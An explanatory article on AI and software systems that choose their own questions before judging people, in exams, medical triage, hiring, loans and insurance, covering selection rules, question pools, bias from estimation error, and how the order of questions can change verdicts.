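# AI systems that choose which questions to ask before judging a person: the risks and how to test for them

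## How a system that chooses its own questions reaches a judgement

Adaptive questioning means choosing each question based on the answers so far. Doctors and interviewers do it in ordinary conversation. *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) dates adaptive testing to 1905, when Alfred Binet built the method into an intelligence test. Software now chooses the questions in licensing exams, in symptom checkers that tell patients how urgently they need care, and in some first-round job interviews. In newer systems, a language model interviews a person, looks up information and then decides the case.

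All of these systems decide both what to ask and what to conclude. A written exam separates these tasks, because examiners set the questions in advance and marking comes later. When one system does both, its choice of questions partly determines the evidence it uses to judge the respondent (the examinee, patient, applicant or borrower who answers).

### The loop

These systems differ in their details, but they all follow the same steps. The system starts with a belief about the respondent, such as an estimate of ability or a list of possible illnesses with a weight on each. A selection rule picks a question from the question pool, which is everything the system is able or allowed to ask, and the system revises its belief based on the answer. It repeats this until the condition in its stopping rule is met. The current belief then becomes a verdict, such as pass or fail, call an ambulance or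 go to a pharmacy, shortlist or reject. The full sequence of questions and answers in one interview is its path, and two people interviewed by the same system can take very different paths.

Zhuang and colleagues describe the exam version in symbols. After *t* answers, a measurement model estimates the examinee's ability, θ*ₜ*, from the record so far. The selection rule picks the question with the highest value at θ*ₜ*, the new answer yields θ*ₜ₊₁*, and the cycle repeats. They explicitly assume that the examinee's true ability stays constant throughout. This assumption is fairly harmless in an exam lasting a few hours, but less reliable in an interview, where a question can jog a memory or put an applicant on guard.

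### How an answer moves a belief

The belief before an answer is called the prior, and the belief after it is the posterior, which then serves as the prior for the next question. In an invented example, 10 of 100 patients who report a bad cough to a symptom checker have pneumonia, so the prior is 10 percent. The system asks about fever. Eight of the 10 patients with pneumonia say yes, and so do 18 of the other 90. The posterior after a yes is therefore 8 in 26, or about 31 percent. After a no, it is 2 in 74, or just under 3 percent.

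The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an answer supports a hypothesis. It is how many times more probable the answer is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. When asked about fever, 80 percent of patients with pneumonia and 20 percent of those without it say yes, so a yes has a ratio of 4. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by 4 gives 4 to 9, which is the same 31 percent. If the system had asked about tiredness instead, and 70 percent of both groups said yes, the ratio would be 1 and neither a yes nor a no would change the odds.

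The system multiplies the ratios from successive questions. This assumes that, among people with the same illness, one answer doesn't help predict the next. Fever and chills tend to occur together, so a system that asks about both and multiplies in both ratios without reducing either counts much of the same evidence twice.

### Four systems at work

An adaptive exam needs a link between ability and answers. Item response theory supplies it, as a family of formulas for the chance of a right answer given the examinee's ability and the features of the question, above all its difficulty. The simplest is the Rasch model, which *Paper- vs. computer-based assessment in high-stakes testing* sets out as follows:

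$$P(\text{right answer}) = \frac{e^{B-D}}{1+e^{B-D}}$$

Here *B* is the person's ability and *D* is the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The chance of a right answer depends only on the gap between them. An examinee of ability 1 has a 50 percent chance on a question of difficulty 1, a 73 percent chance at difficulty 0 and a 27 percent chance at difficulty 2. These probabilities determine how well a question can distinguish an examinee of ability 1 from one of ability −1. At difficulty 0, the stronger examinee answers correctly 73 percent of the time and the weaker one 27 percent, so a right answer favours the stronger one by a likelihood ratio of 2.7. At difficulty −4, they answer correctly 99 and 95 percent of the time, so a right answer barely separates them. More complex models add one parameter for how sharply a question discriminates and another for lucky guesses.

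The NCLEX, the licensing exam for nurses in the United States, works this way. The National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN), which owns the exam, uses the Rasch model. The computer looks for a question that the candidate has about a 50 percent chance of getting right, within limits on content (NCSBN, 2011). NCSBN's *NCLEX Item Selection Video Transcript* (2013) follows an imaginary candidate whose first question is a little below the passing standard. She gets the first two questions right and the next two wrong, so the estimate of her ability rises and then falls. Each estimate comes with a range that contains her true ability with 95 percent certainty, and the range narrows as she answers more questions. Under the rules in NCLEX's *Computerized Adaptive Testing (CAT)*, the exam usually ends once there is 95 percent certainty that the candidate is above or below the standard.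 This takes 85 to 150 questions, according to NCLEX (2026).

A triage chatbot estimates how likely each of many illnesses is, rather than a single ability score. Symptomate, a free public symptom checker from Infermedica, draws on a knowledge base of more than 900 diseases, 1,800 symptoms and 340 risk factors. According to *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* (Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues, 2026), the engine keeps choosing the most informative follow-up question and ends with one of five recommendations, from self-care to an ambulance. Most of these researchers work for Infermedica. Public health services are adopting the approach too. NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* promises that by April 2028 every user of the NHS App will have a triage tool that adapts its questions to them.

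The arithmetic can be much cruder than in the pneumonia example. Löwe and Löwe (2026), in *A light-weight symptom checker and its methodological validation*, publish the full rules of a checker for dogs and cats. If the owner says yes to a symptom, the system multiplies each disease's score by 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, depending on how typical the symptom is of that disease. If the owner says no, it multiplies the score by one minus that figure, and if the owner doesn't know, it leaves the score unchanged. Two diseases that both start at 0.5 therefore move to 0.375 and 0.125 after a yes to a symptom typical of the first and unusual in the second. These scores rank diseases and are not probabilities. The checker also asks about the most likely symptom rather than the most informative one, because Löwe and Löwe want owners to stay engaged. Buyers therefore need to ask what aims a system's selection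 rule serves, since it may serve aims other than accuracy.

Job interviews usually adapt less. The virtual interviewer in *Hi. I'm Molly, Your Virtual Interviewer!* (2024) asked predefined questions, with follow-ups as needed, in three stages: an introduction, hypothetical work situations, and screening on qualifications, availability and pay. *Skin-Deep Bias* (2026) used four set questions for a customer support job, including how the applicant would handle a frustrated customer, and a language model that could clarify and respond in real time. The interview adapts only between the set questions. A loan interview could follow the same pattern, asking every borrower the standard questions and adding three about income for those whose income is irregular. The software need not make the decision alone. In the hiring trial behind *Better Together* (2025), the AI interview produced a report and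 a pass threshold, and recruiters with thousands of applicants could concentrate on those who had passed.

The fourth kind of system gathers facts from records as well as from the person. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, reserve the term "recruiting agent" for a system that tracks the state of a case, makes observations through tools and adapts its next step to what it finds. A similar agent ruling on a benefit claim might ask when the claimant's job ended, open the payroll record, find a later date and ask about the difference. Opening the record also counts as asking a question, although the claimant doesn't see it.

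A language model can write its next question straight from the transcript without storing an explicit estimate, so researchers who want to study the model's beliefs have to compute an estimate separately. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) does this for guessing tasks with a hidden target. Each question sorts the possible targets by whether the answer would be yes, no or unclear. The actual reply then raises the weight of the targets that fit it and lowers the weight of those that don't. No target is ruled out completely, since replies to free-form questions can be wrong.

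### The fixed questionnaire

The older alternative is to ask everyone the same questions. *Contrasting rule and machine learning based digital self triage systems* lists American triage tools of both kinds. Isabel asks seven standard questions whatever the complaint, while Buoy picks each question from a stock of 30,000. An advantage of fixed forms, which Benton (2021) explains for English school exams in *Item response theory, computer adaptive testing and the risk of self-deception*, is that if one student ranks above another, it is because that student answered more of the same questions correctly. A fixed form may still contain bad questions, but everyone gets the same ones, and a critic can find them by reading the form.

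In an adaptive exam, candidates' counts of right answers can't be compared directly, because the system gives stronger candidates harder questions. Their scores are comparable only to the extent that the model used to put different questions on a common scale is correct. Exam boards have such a model and try out their questions on large samples beforehand, but an AI interviewer that improvises its follow-up questions has no measurements of how difficult they are.

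### Why people build adaptive systems anyway

A computerized adaptive test (CAT) is an exam in which software picks each question to suit the current estimate of the candidate's ability. Its main attraction is that it is shorter than a fixed exam, which makes strong candidates work through easy questions that reveal little about them and leads weak candidates to guess at hard ones. NCSBN points out that a guess succeeds 25 percent of the time on NCLEX questions with four options. Benton cites a 1998 estimate by Straetmans and Eggen that a CAT needs on average about 60 percent as many questions as a paper test. Others put the figure at half.

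Benton's own results are a reason to discount such figures. He took 159 real exams, each with at least 5,000 students, and kept only half the marks for every student. One version kept the same questions for everyone. In another, an adaptive rule chose the questions for each student, starting from a prior centred on average ability and updating after each answer. The best adaptive half was worth 81 percent of a full-length exam by the reliability statistic that the item response model produces, but only 69 percent by how well the scores predicted the same students' results in other exams. A fixed half chosen with the same model was worth 66 percent on that second measure, so adapting to each student added very little.

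When Benton repeated the exercise on simulated answers that fitted the model perfectly, most of the discrepancy between the two measures disappeared. This suggests that small errors in the model caused it, although the usual checks of fit had found almost nothing wrong. His data understate what a real CAT could do, because the median exam had only 32 questions and an operational system chooses from a far larger pool. Even so, a buyer who hears that adaptive questioning needs 40 percent fewer questions should ask how it compares with a well-chosen fixed form of the same length, with both scored against a measure outside the test.

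The gains can be much larger where a few answers reveal a lot. *VISTA* (2026) infers people's values from their survey answers and predicts their remaining answers. On one survey with 131 available questions, it achieved 70.1 percent of the full survey's gain in accuracy after two questions. A standard CAT method using the same questions never exceeded 40.8 percent. The reduction in questions therefore depends heavily on the underlying model, not just on asking adaptively.

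Adaptive systems can also follow up when an answer is vague. *Patient Triage*, a help page by Davies for software that British GP practices use, describes an AI feature that asks patients for more detail when their written request lacks it, so the doctor doesn't have to. It is less clear whether this makes the process easier for the respondent. Symptomate uses the same engine for a closed questionnaire and a language-model chat, and Marecka and colleagues found that the chat took a median of 8 minutes 21 seconds, against 4 minutes 25 seconds for the questionnaire. The chat collected more medical findings (a median of 36 against 32), but 54 percent of users finished it, compared with 73 percent for the questionnaire.

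### What the file leaves out

A reviewer who doubts a verdict from a fixed form can judge the recorded answers again. A reviewer can also check whether the verdict from an adaptive interview fits the answers, but the record contains only answers to the questions the system chose to ask. The irregular earner in the loan example may have a signed contract that starts next month. If the system never asked a question that would have let the borrower mention it, the refusal will fit the record, and a reviewer who has only the record will agree with it.

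What Symptomate records about a patient depends heavily on the questions it asks. A history of a stressful situation appeared in 13.3 percent of interviews with its chat version and 1 percent of its questionnaires. Users chose the version themselves, so the two groups were not identical, but Marecka and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to one open question, asked only in the chat, about recent changes and other relevant context. When a questionnaire record doesn't mention stress, a reader can't tell whether the patient had none or was never asked.

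A system that chooses its own questions can make several kinds of error. It might reach a different verdict on the same person if the questions came in a different order (path dependence). Its choice and wording of questions might favour one conclusion, even if nobody intended it (steering). It might also settle on an answer before it has asked enough (premature closure), or question some groups less fully or less fairly than others.

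## Setting what may be asked and how the next question is picked

Before the first interview, the designer of an adaptive system decides which questions go into the pool and which rule selects among them. In the loan example, the lender refused a borrower whose signed contract never came up. The pool may have contained no question about future contracts, or the selection rule may have ranked that question too low to ask. These faults need different repairs, so an auditor has to examine the pool and the rule separately.

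### The question pool

The most tightly controlled pool is a calibrated item bank, a stock of finished questions that examiners have tried out on real people. These trials measure how difficult each question is and, in some exams, how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones. An auditor can read every question, check how many people tried it, and rerun the selection rule on a candidate's answers to see whether it picks the same questions.

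Exam owners regularly replace questions in their item banks for security. Measuring the difficulty of new questions is expensive, so owners may estimate it from live exam answers instead. *Addressing Selection Bias in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2023) shows how this can fail. An adaptive exam gives hard questions mostly to strong candidates, who often get them right, so the questions look easier than they are. The researchers re-estimated question difficulties using answers from 125 users of an SAT practice test, each of whom had answered 10 of the 52 questions in a reading section. The new difficulty ranking barely matched the one from a large ordinary sample (a rank correlation of 0.09). Some of that mismatch must be noise, because each question had only about 24 answers, but an auditor should still ask whether the difficulty figures came from adaptive sessions.

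A scripted tree fixes the wording of every question and which question follows each answer. Its questions usually have no measured difficulty, but an auditor can follow every branch. Ten yes-or-no questions in a row produce at most 1,024 paths, and a program can list every path and its verdict. An auditor can use that list to find, for example, a branch on which a patient with chest pain is never asked about breathlessness.

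A looser design fixes only the topics and lets a language model write the follow-up questions, as the AI job interviewers with four set questions do. The auditor can check the list for missing or improper topics and check afterwards which topics each respondent was asked about. The model writes the follow-ups only after someone answers, so the auditor has to judge them from a sample of transcripts.

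With unrestricted generation, the language model may write any question, so there is no pool to inspect. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, point out that no computer can score every possible question, so their system has the model propose a short list at each turn and scores only the questions on it. That list is in effect the pool for the turn, and a question missing from it can't be asked, however useful it would have been. If the system saves these lists, an auditor can read them. The auditor can also run many trial interviews to see whether the model breaks written prohibitions, such as a ban on asking about pregnancy. Finding no violations makes a breach unlikely but can't rule it out.

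### Predicted answers and looked-up records

Some systems fill in answers without asking. Silva, Teixeira and Lima (2026), in *AI in Insurance*, describe ARQuest, a prototype questionnaire for life insurance in Portugal. The applicant enters basic details such as age and location, and can link health records, fitness data and Instagram posts. Software captions the photographs and adds public health statistics for the applicant's municipality. A language model picks out likely risks from a fixed list and predicts the applicant's answers to the questions attached to each. The applicant can review and correct the predictions, but this step is optional in the framework. The model then asks about the remaining risks one at a time.

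A predicted answer is based partly on data about other people. The inputs include statistics for the applicant's municipality, so two applicants with the same health and habits can start with different predicted answers because of where they live. ARQuest compares predictions with applicants' corrections, and its designers interpret frequent large differences as a sign that either the model performed badly or the applicant meant to mislead. An honest applicant with an unusual life could therefore attract suspicion by correcting the predictions. An auditor should insist that the record keep predicted answers separate from those the applicant gave, and should check how many verdicts would change if unconfirmed predictions were removed.

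Silva and colleagues tested ARQuest on 85 synthetic applicants. They calculated each applicant's "true" risk from the answers to every question in their dataset and compared it with the score from each questionnaire.

| Version | Questions asked (average) | Correlation with true risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed form | 30 | 0.9 |
| Adaptive, GPT-4.1 | 15 | 0.7 |
| Adaptive, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9 | 0.4 |

They attribute the loss mainly to a lack of questions about family history, where many applicants had something to report. The scoring made the omission worse because risk starts at zero and can only rise, so a skipped topic counts as if the applicant had given the safest answer. Seven of the ten real people who tried both versions preferred the adaptive one, which shows that users can prefer a questionnaire that measures them less well.

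*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks a user about five preferences, such as how much detail an explanation should have, and predicts the others from patterns among earlier users. A wrong prediction here produces a badly pitched explanation, which is less serious than in insurance, where it can change the price of a policy.

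For an agent that looks up records, the pool also includes every database the agent can open. Choudhury and colleagues note that their method for scoring questions to a person also works for retrieving a document or calling another program. Auditors can check this part of the pool strictly, because software settings control which databases the agent can open, even when the model writes its questions freely.

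### Two ways to score a question

According to Fink, König and Frey (2025), in *Accounting for item calibration error in computerized adaptive testing*, the most common selection rule in adaptive exams picks the question with the most Fisher information at the current estimate of ability. Fisher information measures how precisely an answer helps to locate the examinee on the ability scale:

$$I = a^2\,p(1-p)$$

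Here *p* is the examinee's chance of a right answer and *a* is the question's discrimination, or how sharply that chance rises with ability. The Rasch model treats all questions as equally discriminating, so *a* is 1 and the information is *p*(1−*p*). For a question matched to the examinee's ability, *p* is 0.5 and the information is 0.25. For a question two units too hard, *p* is about 0.12 and the information falls to about 0.105. The examinee will very likely get the harder question wrong, so a wrong answer reveals little.

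Information adds up over questions, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. Sixteen matched questions give a total of 4 and a standard error of 0.5. If the questions were two units too hard, it would take about 38 to reach the same precision.

Systems that choose among separate hypotheses, such as illnesses, more often use expected information gain. It relies on entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits: an even choice between two possibilities has an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has an entropy of 0. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer:

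$$\text{EIG} = H(\text{now}) - \sum_{\text{answers}} P(\text{answer})\,H(\text{after that answer})$$

Suppose two illnesses are equally likely, and 80 percent of patients with the first and 20 percent of patients with the second would say yes to a question. A yes raises the probability of the first illness to 80 percent, and a no lowers it to 20 percent. Either answer reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.722 bits, a gain of 0.278 bits. For a second question, the shares who would say yes are 95 percent and 60 percent. A no is strong evidence because it lowers the probability of the first illness to 11 percent, but fewer than a quarter of patients will say no. A yes raises the probability only to 61 percent. On average, the second question gains about 0.14 bits, half as much as the first.

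Early in an interview, the two rules can lead to different questions. Fisher information in its usual form depends on a single estimate of ability, which may be far off after three answers, while expected information gain averages over all the possibilities that remain. Exam developers can do something similar by averaging Fisher information over the plausible range of abilities, as Benton did in the adaptive versions of his exams.

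Neither rule accounts for how much harm a mistake would do. If the chance of a heart attack is 2 percent, the uncertainty about it is only 0.14 bits, so no question can provide more information than that about whether the patient is having one. A question that separates two equally likely rashes can provide twice as much, so a triage system that follows the score alone may ask about the rash first. To prevent this, designers have to give dangerous conditions extra weight or make the emergency questions compulsory.

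### How language-model systems choose

The simplest approach is to prompt a language model to ask whatever it needs to know. *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) tested this by turning medical exam questions into interviews. The model started with only the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and could either question a simulated patient or choose one of the multiple-choice answers. Letting models ask questions lowered their accuracy by an average of 11.3 percent, in relative terms, compared with making them answer immediately. GPT-3.5's accuracy, for example, fell from 45.6 to 42.2 percent. With the whole record, it was 55.8 percent.

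In most cases the models asked nothing. When they did ask, they often repeated themselves or asked for facts that weren't in the patient's record. Removing the repeats and rewriting GPT-3.5's dialogues as plain paragraphs raised its accuracy by 5.7 percentage points, so the model had collected useful facts but used them poorly. Accuracy also improved when a separate step made the model rate its confidence before deciding whether to ask. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do much better. Even so, plain prompting gives an auditor no written selection rule to inspect or rerun.

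Choudhury and colleagues add an explicit calculation. Their system, BED-LLM, works through the following steps at each turn:

1. The language model lists hypotheses, and the system discards those that contradict the answers so far.
2. The model proposes several candidate questions.
3. For each question, the model estimates how likely each answer would be under each hypothesis.
4. The system calculates the expected information gain of every candidate and asks the one with the highest score.

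They illustrate this with the game of 20 Questions, at a point where the target is known to be a man born in the 20th century. Asking whether he is European gains 0.80 bits, because the question splits the remaining candidates evenly and has a clear answer for each. Asking whether he prefers thrash metal to death metal gains 0.01 bits. The answer is almost as hard to predict, but it would stay hard to predict even if the man's identity were known. A rule based only on how unpredictable the answers are would rate the two questions about equally.

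When GPT-4o had to guess 100 celebrities, it identified 45 with plain prompting and 86 with BED-LLM. It identified only 50 when it was shown the same candidate questions and judged for itself which was most informative, and 52 when the system kept the calculation but skipped the check for contradictions. BED-LLM therefore needed both the calculation and the check. However, another language model supplied the answers, and celebrities have fixed, well-known attributes, whereas an applicant's reliability is much harder to establish with yes-or-no questions.

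*MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to diagnosis. The system generates questions that could refute the leading diagnosis, questions that could confirm less likely ones, and one exploratory question. It then scores them with a modified information gain that treats related diseases as partly the same, so that separating two kinds of pneumonia counts for less than separating pneumonia from a heart attack. One case was a 50-year-old man who had had severe lower chest pain for an hour. A comparison system without the scoring asked ten questions, mostly about the heart, lungs and blood vessels, including two about differences in pulse between limbs, and wrongly diagnosed acute coronary syndrome. MedClarify asked whether the pain spread to his back, whether he had vomited and whether he had been drinking, and correctly diagnosed acute pancreatitis.

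Over 469 cases with most of the clinical information hidden, MedClarify was right 26.9 percentage points more often than a model that asked no questions, and 5.7 points more often than a model that asked follow-up questions without scoring them. This second difference measures the effect of the selection rule, and it may shrink as models improve. On one set of 129 cases, scoring added 7.8 points for DeepSeek-R1 but only 2.3 points, or three patients, for GPT-5.1. The simulated patients also gave clear yes-or-no answers, which real patients often don't.

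A selection rule can also work without numbers. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (Marozzo and Liò, 2026) describes a system for diagnosing technical faults in which two separate lines of reasoning each lead to a possible cause. If the causes differ, the system asks a question whose answer would help distinguish them. For example, when a water pump sometimes fails to start, one line may point to the pressure switch and the other to the starting capacitor, so the system asks whether the motor is silent or hums. An auditor can read and dispute the reasons for asking a question, but can't check them by recalculation.

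*MoBayes* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) separates the inference from the language. A conventional program holds a table with the prior probability of each disease and the probability of each answer given that disease. The program updates the probabilities, picks the question with the highest expected information gain and decides when to stop. The language model only words the question and converts the patient's reply into a value with one of five confidence labels, so that "I think I had a fever" counts for less than a plain yes. The model receives no information about which diagnosis is ahead, apart from a rough signal that sets its tone. This design gives an auditor nearly as much to work with as an item bank does. Anyone can inspect the table and recompute each step from the recorded values, but the auditor still has to check the converted replies against the transcript.

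On 100 synthetic patients, MoBayes diagnosed 82 correctly, while the best rival using the same small language model diagnosed 60. MoBayes had an advantage because its table came from about a million records in the same synthetic dataset. On a set of cases based on medical licensing questions, where a language model had supplied the table, MoBayes got 70 right and the best rival got 80. The design therefore depends on the quality of the table. It also can't diagnose a disease that is missing from the table, and it doesn't use anything a patient says beyond answering the question. If a patient answers a question about fever with "no, but my left arm hurts", the calculation leaves out the arm pain. In a loan interview, the same design would leave out the signed contract if the borrower mentioned it unprompted.

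### How a reasonable rule picks poor questions

A selection rule uses estimates of how good each question is, and some of those estimates are too high by chance. Because the rule favours questions with high estimates, it picks the overestimated ones more often than it should. Test researchers call this capitalisation on chance. Suppose a bank holds 300 questions with a true discrimination of 1, but the estimates vary around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Leaving difficulty aside, the 20 questions with the highest estimates will have an average estimate of about 1.39. Information depends on the square of discrimination, so the system will calculate that these questions provide nearly twice as much information as they do. The margin of error it reports will then be too small, and an exam that ends at a set margin of error will end too soon.

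Fink and colleagues simulated how errors in estimating question properties affect ability scores. They built a bank of 300 questions and estimated each one's difficulty and discrimination from 100, 300 or 500 simulated answers per question. They then gave adaptive exams of 20, 30 or 40 questions to 1,000 simulated examinees at each of 13 ability levels. When the exam treated the estimates as exact, its ability scores were off by up to 40 percent of a standard deviation. The errors were largest with 100 answers per question and for examinees far above or below average, and some remained at the extremes even with 500. An exam whose pass mark is far from average ability is therefore especially vulnerable. A Rasch exam avoids part of the problem because it doesn't estimate discrimination, so it can't favor questions whose discrimination is overestimated. The simulated answers fitted the measurement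 model perfectly, so real exams have further sources of error.

The same effect probably occurs in language-model systems that score their own candidate questions, because they also pick the highest of several uncertain estimates. None of the studies of BED-LLM, MedClarify and MoBayes described here measures how large the effect is.

Benton's experiment with 159 shortened exams shows that accurate estimates don't solve every problem. Each exam had enough students to make capitalisation on chance negligible. He used GCSEs, A levels and similar exams from 2013 to 2017, and kept only those with at least 20 questions, none of them optional or worth more than five marks. He also required that a single ability could account for the answers, which eliminated several hundred exams. He made five half-length versions of each remaining exam. For one, he chose questions at random. For the other four,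 he chose questions for their expected information, either once for everyone or separately for each student, and in each case he used both a Rasch model and a model that also estimates discrimination.

The table gives the averages. Reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the model's estimate of how free the scores are from random error. Predictive value is the correlation between the scores and the students' other exam results that season.

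| Version | Reliability | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Full exam | 0.878 (Rasch: 0.881) | 0.806 |
| Adaptive half, with discrimination | 0.853 | 0.785 |
| Fixed half, with discrimination | 0.835 | 0.782 |
| Adaptive half, Rasch | 0.829 | 0.777 |
| Fixed half, Rasch | 0.814 | 0.776 |
| Random half | 0.786 (Rasch: 0.791) | 0.761 |

The two models calculate reliability differently, so reliability figures can only be compared within the same model. Under the model that includes discrimination, adapting the questions to each student raised reliability by 0.018 but predictive value by only 0.003. Under the Rasch model, the gains were 0.015 and 0.001. Choosing questions well improved predictive value far more than adapting them did, since even the weakest informed version beat the random half by 0.015.

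Benton suggests that selecting questions may shift what an exam measures. If most of a biology paper is about genetics, for instance, scores on the ecology questions will agree less with scores on the rest, so those questions will look worse at separating stronger students from weaker ones. A rule that drops them produces more consistent scores, but for a narrower subject. The usual checks of fit to the Rasch model would be unlikely to catch this, since only 70 of his 4,970 questions failed them. The differences he found are small, and he doesn't conclude that adaptive exams are bad.

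Most selection rules also look only one question ahead. Kesmen and colleagues use the standard term for this, "myopic". Suppose a lender's system can ask about signed contracts only after a borrower has said that they freelance. Half of all borrowers freelance, and they repay as often as anyone else, so the question about freelancing gives 0 bits of information about repayment. Among freelancers, 80 percent of those who will repay have a signed contract, against 20 percent of those who won't. With even odds of repayment, the contract question gives 0.278 bits for half of the borrowers, so the pair of questions gives 0.139 bits on average. If each of the other questions gives 0.05 bits, two of them give only 0.10. The one-step rule still picks them, because it compares 0.05 with the 0 bits from the freelancing question and so never gets to the contract question.

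Looking further ahead takes much more computation. With 100 yes-or-no questions, a one-step rule calculates 100 scores, while looking one question further requires another 19,800. An alternative is reinforcement learning, which trains a system on complete interviews and rewards it for good final results. Bose and colleagues compared this with one-step information gain in predicting preferences. The information-gain system matched users' preferences 80.8 percent of the time, and the reinforcement-learning system 68.5 percent. Training on whole interviews had produced something close to a fixed questionnaire. When two users answered the same question differently, the reinforcement-learning system changed its next question in at most 28 percent of cases, compared with 39 to 62 percent for the information-gain system.

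### Quotas, exposure limits and honest uncertainty

Exam developers have three standard remedies. The first is a content quota, which sets a minimum number of questions per topic regardless of the scores. It counters both the narrowing that Benton suspects and the one-step problem, if it covers the follow-up as well as the opening question. The fixed form in the ARQuest trial had ten questions on each of three topics, including family history. A smaller quota would have forced the adaptive version to ask about family history, which it neglected.

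Exposure limits cap how often the exam may use any one question, mainly for security, because candidates remember and share questions that come up constantly. They also stop the system from giving the same few overrated questions to almost everyone. Quotas and exposure limits both reduce the gain from adapting. Benton reports that the test researcher Martha Stocking jokingly called exams with all these constraints "barely adaptive tests". A buyer should therefore ask for efficiency figures measured with the quotas and limits switched on.

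The third remedy is to allow for uncertainty in the estimates of question quality. Fink and colleagues tried three versions. Correcting only the ability estimate removed 33 percent of the bias in the worst cases. Adding a second correction, which averages each question's information over its plausible difficulty and discrimination, removed 69 percent. A fully Bayesian version, which carries the uncertainty through every step from the first trial of the questions to the final score, removed 84 percent. With 300 or more answers per question, its scores were almost unbiased. Computing time is no longer an obstacle, since an earlier implementation needed about 0.015 seconds between one answer and the next question.

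A system that invents its questions has no record of how earlier respondents answered them, so its developers can't apply the third remedy in this form. An exposure limit also has little effect when the wording is always new. Developers can still set quotas by topic. For example, a lender could require at least one question about future income in every interview, and a program separate from the language model could check that the system had asked one before letting it decide.

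## Testing whether the order of questions changes the verdict

A quota can make a lender's system ask every borrower about future income, but it doesn't determine whether that question comes second or ninth. In a well-built exam, when a question is asked doesn't affect how its answer counts. Exam researchers proved this under certain conditions, and testers can look for path dependence where a system fails to meet them.

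### When scoring can ignore the choice of questions

An adaptive exam skips most of the questions in its pool, so every examinee's record has gaps. The gaps aren't random, because a strong examinee is asked few easy questions. Mislevy and Wu (1996), in *Missing Responses and IRT Ability Estimation*, worked out when a scorer may ignore the reason for such gaps. Jewsbury, Lu and van Rijn (2024) explain in *A General Framework for Modeling Missing Data Due to Item Selection* that the scorer may ignore it in an adaptive exam that measures a single ability.

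The reason lies in the probability of a whole record:

$$P(\text{record}\mid\theta)=\prod_t P(q_t\mid\text{answers before } t)\;P(y_t\mid q_t,\theta)$$

Here θ is the examinee's ability, *qₜ* is the *t*-th question and *yₜ* is the answer to it. The selection rule uses only the earlier answers, so the first factor is the same for every possible θ and cancels when the scorer compares one ability with another. That leaves a product of ordinary answer probabilities, which is the same in any order. Two examinees who give the same answers to the same questions therefore get the same estimate, whatever the order and whoever chose the questions. If two paths contain different questions, the estimates can differ by chance, as they would on two different paper exams.

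The selection rule must depend only on answers that the scorer also uses. If it also depends on outside information, such as an examinee's education or location, Jewsbury and colleagues say the analysis has to include that information too. They are mainly concerned with estimating how difficult questions are. Their argument implies that including every answer that influenced which questions came next can avoid the bias that Kwon and colleagues found in difficulty figures from live exams.

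An AI interviewer can easily break this condition. Suppose it asks a follow-up because an applicant hesitated, but passes only the words to the scoring program. The hesitation affected which question came next and may be evidence about the applicant, but the scoring program can't account for it. An auditor should therefore ask for a list of everything the selection rule receives and compare it with what the scoring program receives.

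*Nonlinear sequential designs for logistic item response theory models* (2009) proves that if a Rasch exam always asks the most informative question, its estimate converges on the true ability as the number of questions grows. The effect of early bad luck eventually disappears, but an interview of 10 or 20 questions may end long before that.

### What breaks the guarantee

The formula needs accurate answer probabilities. If the difficulty figures are wrong, the system misjudges the answers and picks badly matched questions. LEVANTE, a research network that studies children's learning, simulated both effects. Rescoring the answers with better difficulty figures removed most of the error. The rest came from the choice of questions, and later analysis cannot repair it because the system never collected answers to the questions it should have asked.

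The formula also assumes that an answer depends only on the person and the current question. Survey researchers have long known that question order can also change people's answers, "sometimes dramatically", according to *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026). An applicant who has just explained a dismissal may describe a past success more cautiously than one who starts with the success. Shuffling the finished transcript won't reveal this effect, because it doesn't change the answers the applicant gave in the original order.

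A language model that reads a transcript and gives a verdict may not weigh the answers as the formula does. It can give the first few answers too much weight, or let them affect how it interprets later ones. Even a system that weighs every answer correctly can give different verdicts for different orders if it stops before asking every question, as a small example shows.

Suppose a lender's system starts with even odds that a borrower will repay and stops asking questions once it is 90 percent certain either way. The borrower would give favourable answers to two questions, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, and unfavourable answers to two others, each with a ratio of 1/3. All four answers together would leave the odds even, because 3 × 3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1. If the two favourable answers come first, the odds rise to 3 and then to 9, which is 90 percent, and the system accepts the borrower. If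 the two unfavourable answers come first, the odds fall to 1/3 and then to 1/9, and the system rejects the same borrower. In the other four possible orders of favourable and unfavourable answers, the odds stay between 1/3 and 3, so the system asks all four questions and finishes at even odds.

The system's calculations are correct in all of these cases. Among borrowers whose first two answers are favourable, 90 percent will repay, but the system can't identify which of them would answer the next two questions unfavourably. If 75 percent of good borrowers and 25 percent of bad ones answer each question favourably, about 21 percent of all borrowers would give two favourable and two unfavourable answers. With the questions in random order, a third of those borrowers, or about 7 percent of everyone interviewed, get a verdict that the remaining answers would have cancelled. A higher threshold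 would reduce this share but lengthen the interviews.

### Early mistakes in adaptive exams

The oldest evidence that early mistakes can lower a final score comes from exams. *I've Fallen and I Can't Get Up* (Rulison and Loken, 2009) examined able students who made mistakes on the first questions of an adaptive exam. Their ability estimates dropped and then rose until the exam ended, which suggests that a longer exam would have raised them further. Even after 45 questions, their final scores were considerably too low. Weak students who began with lucky guesses gained much less than the able students lost.

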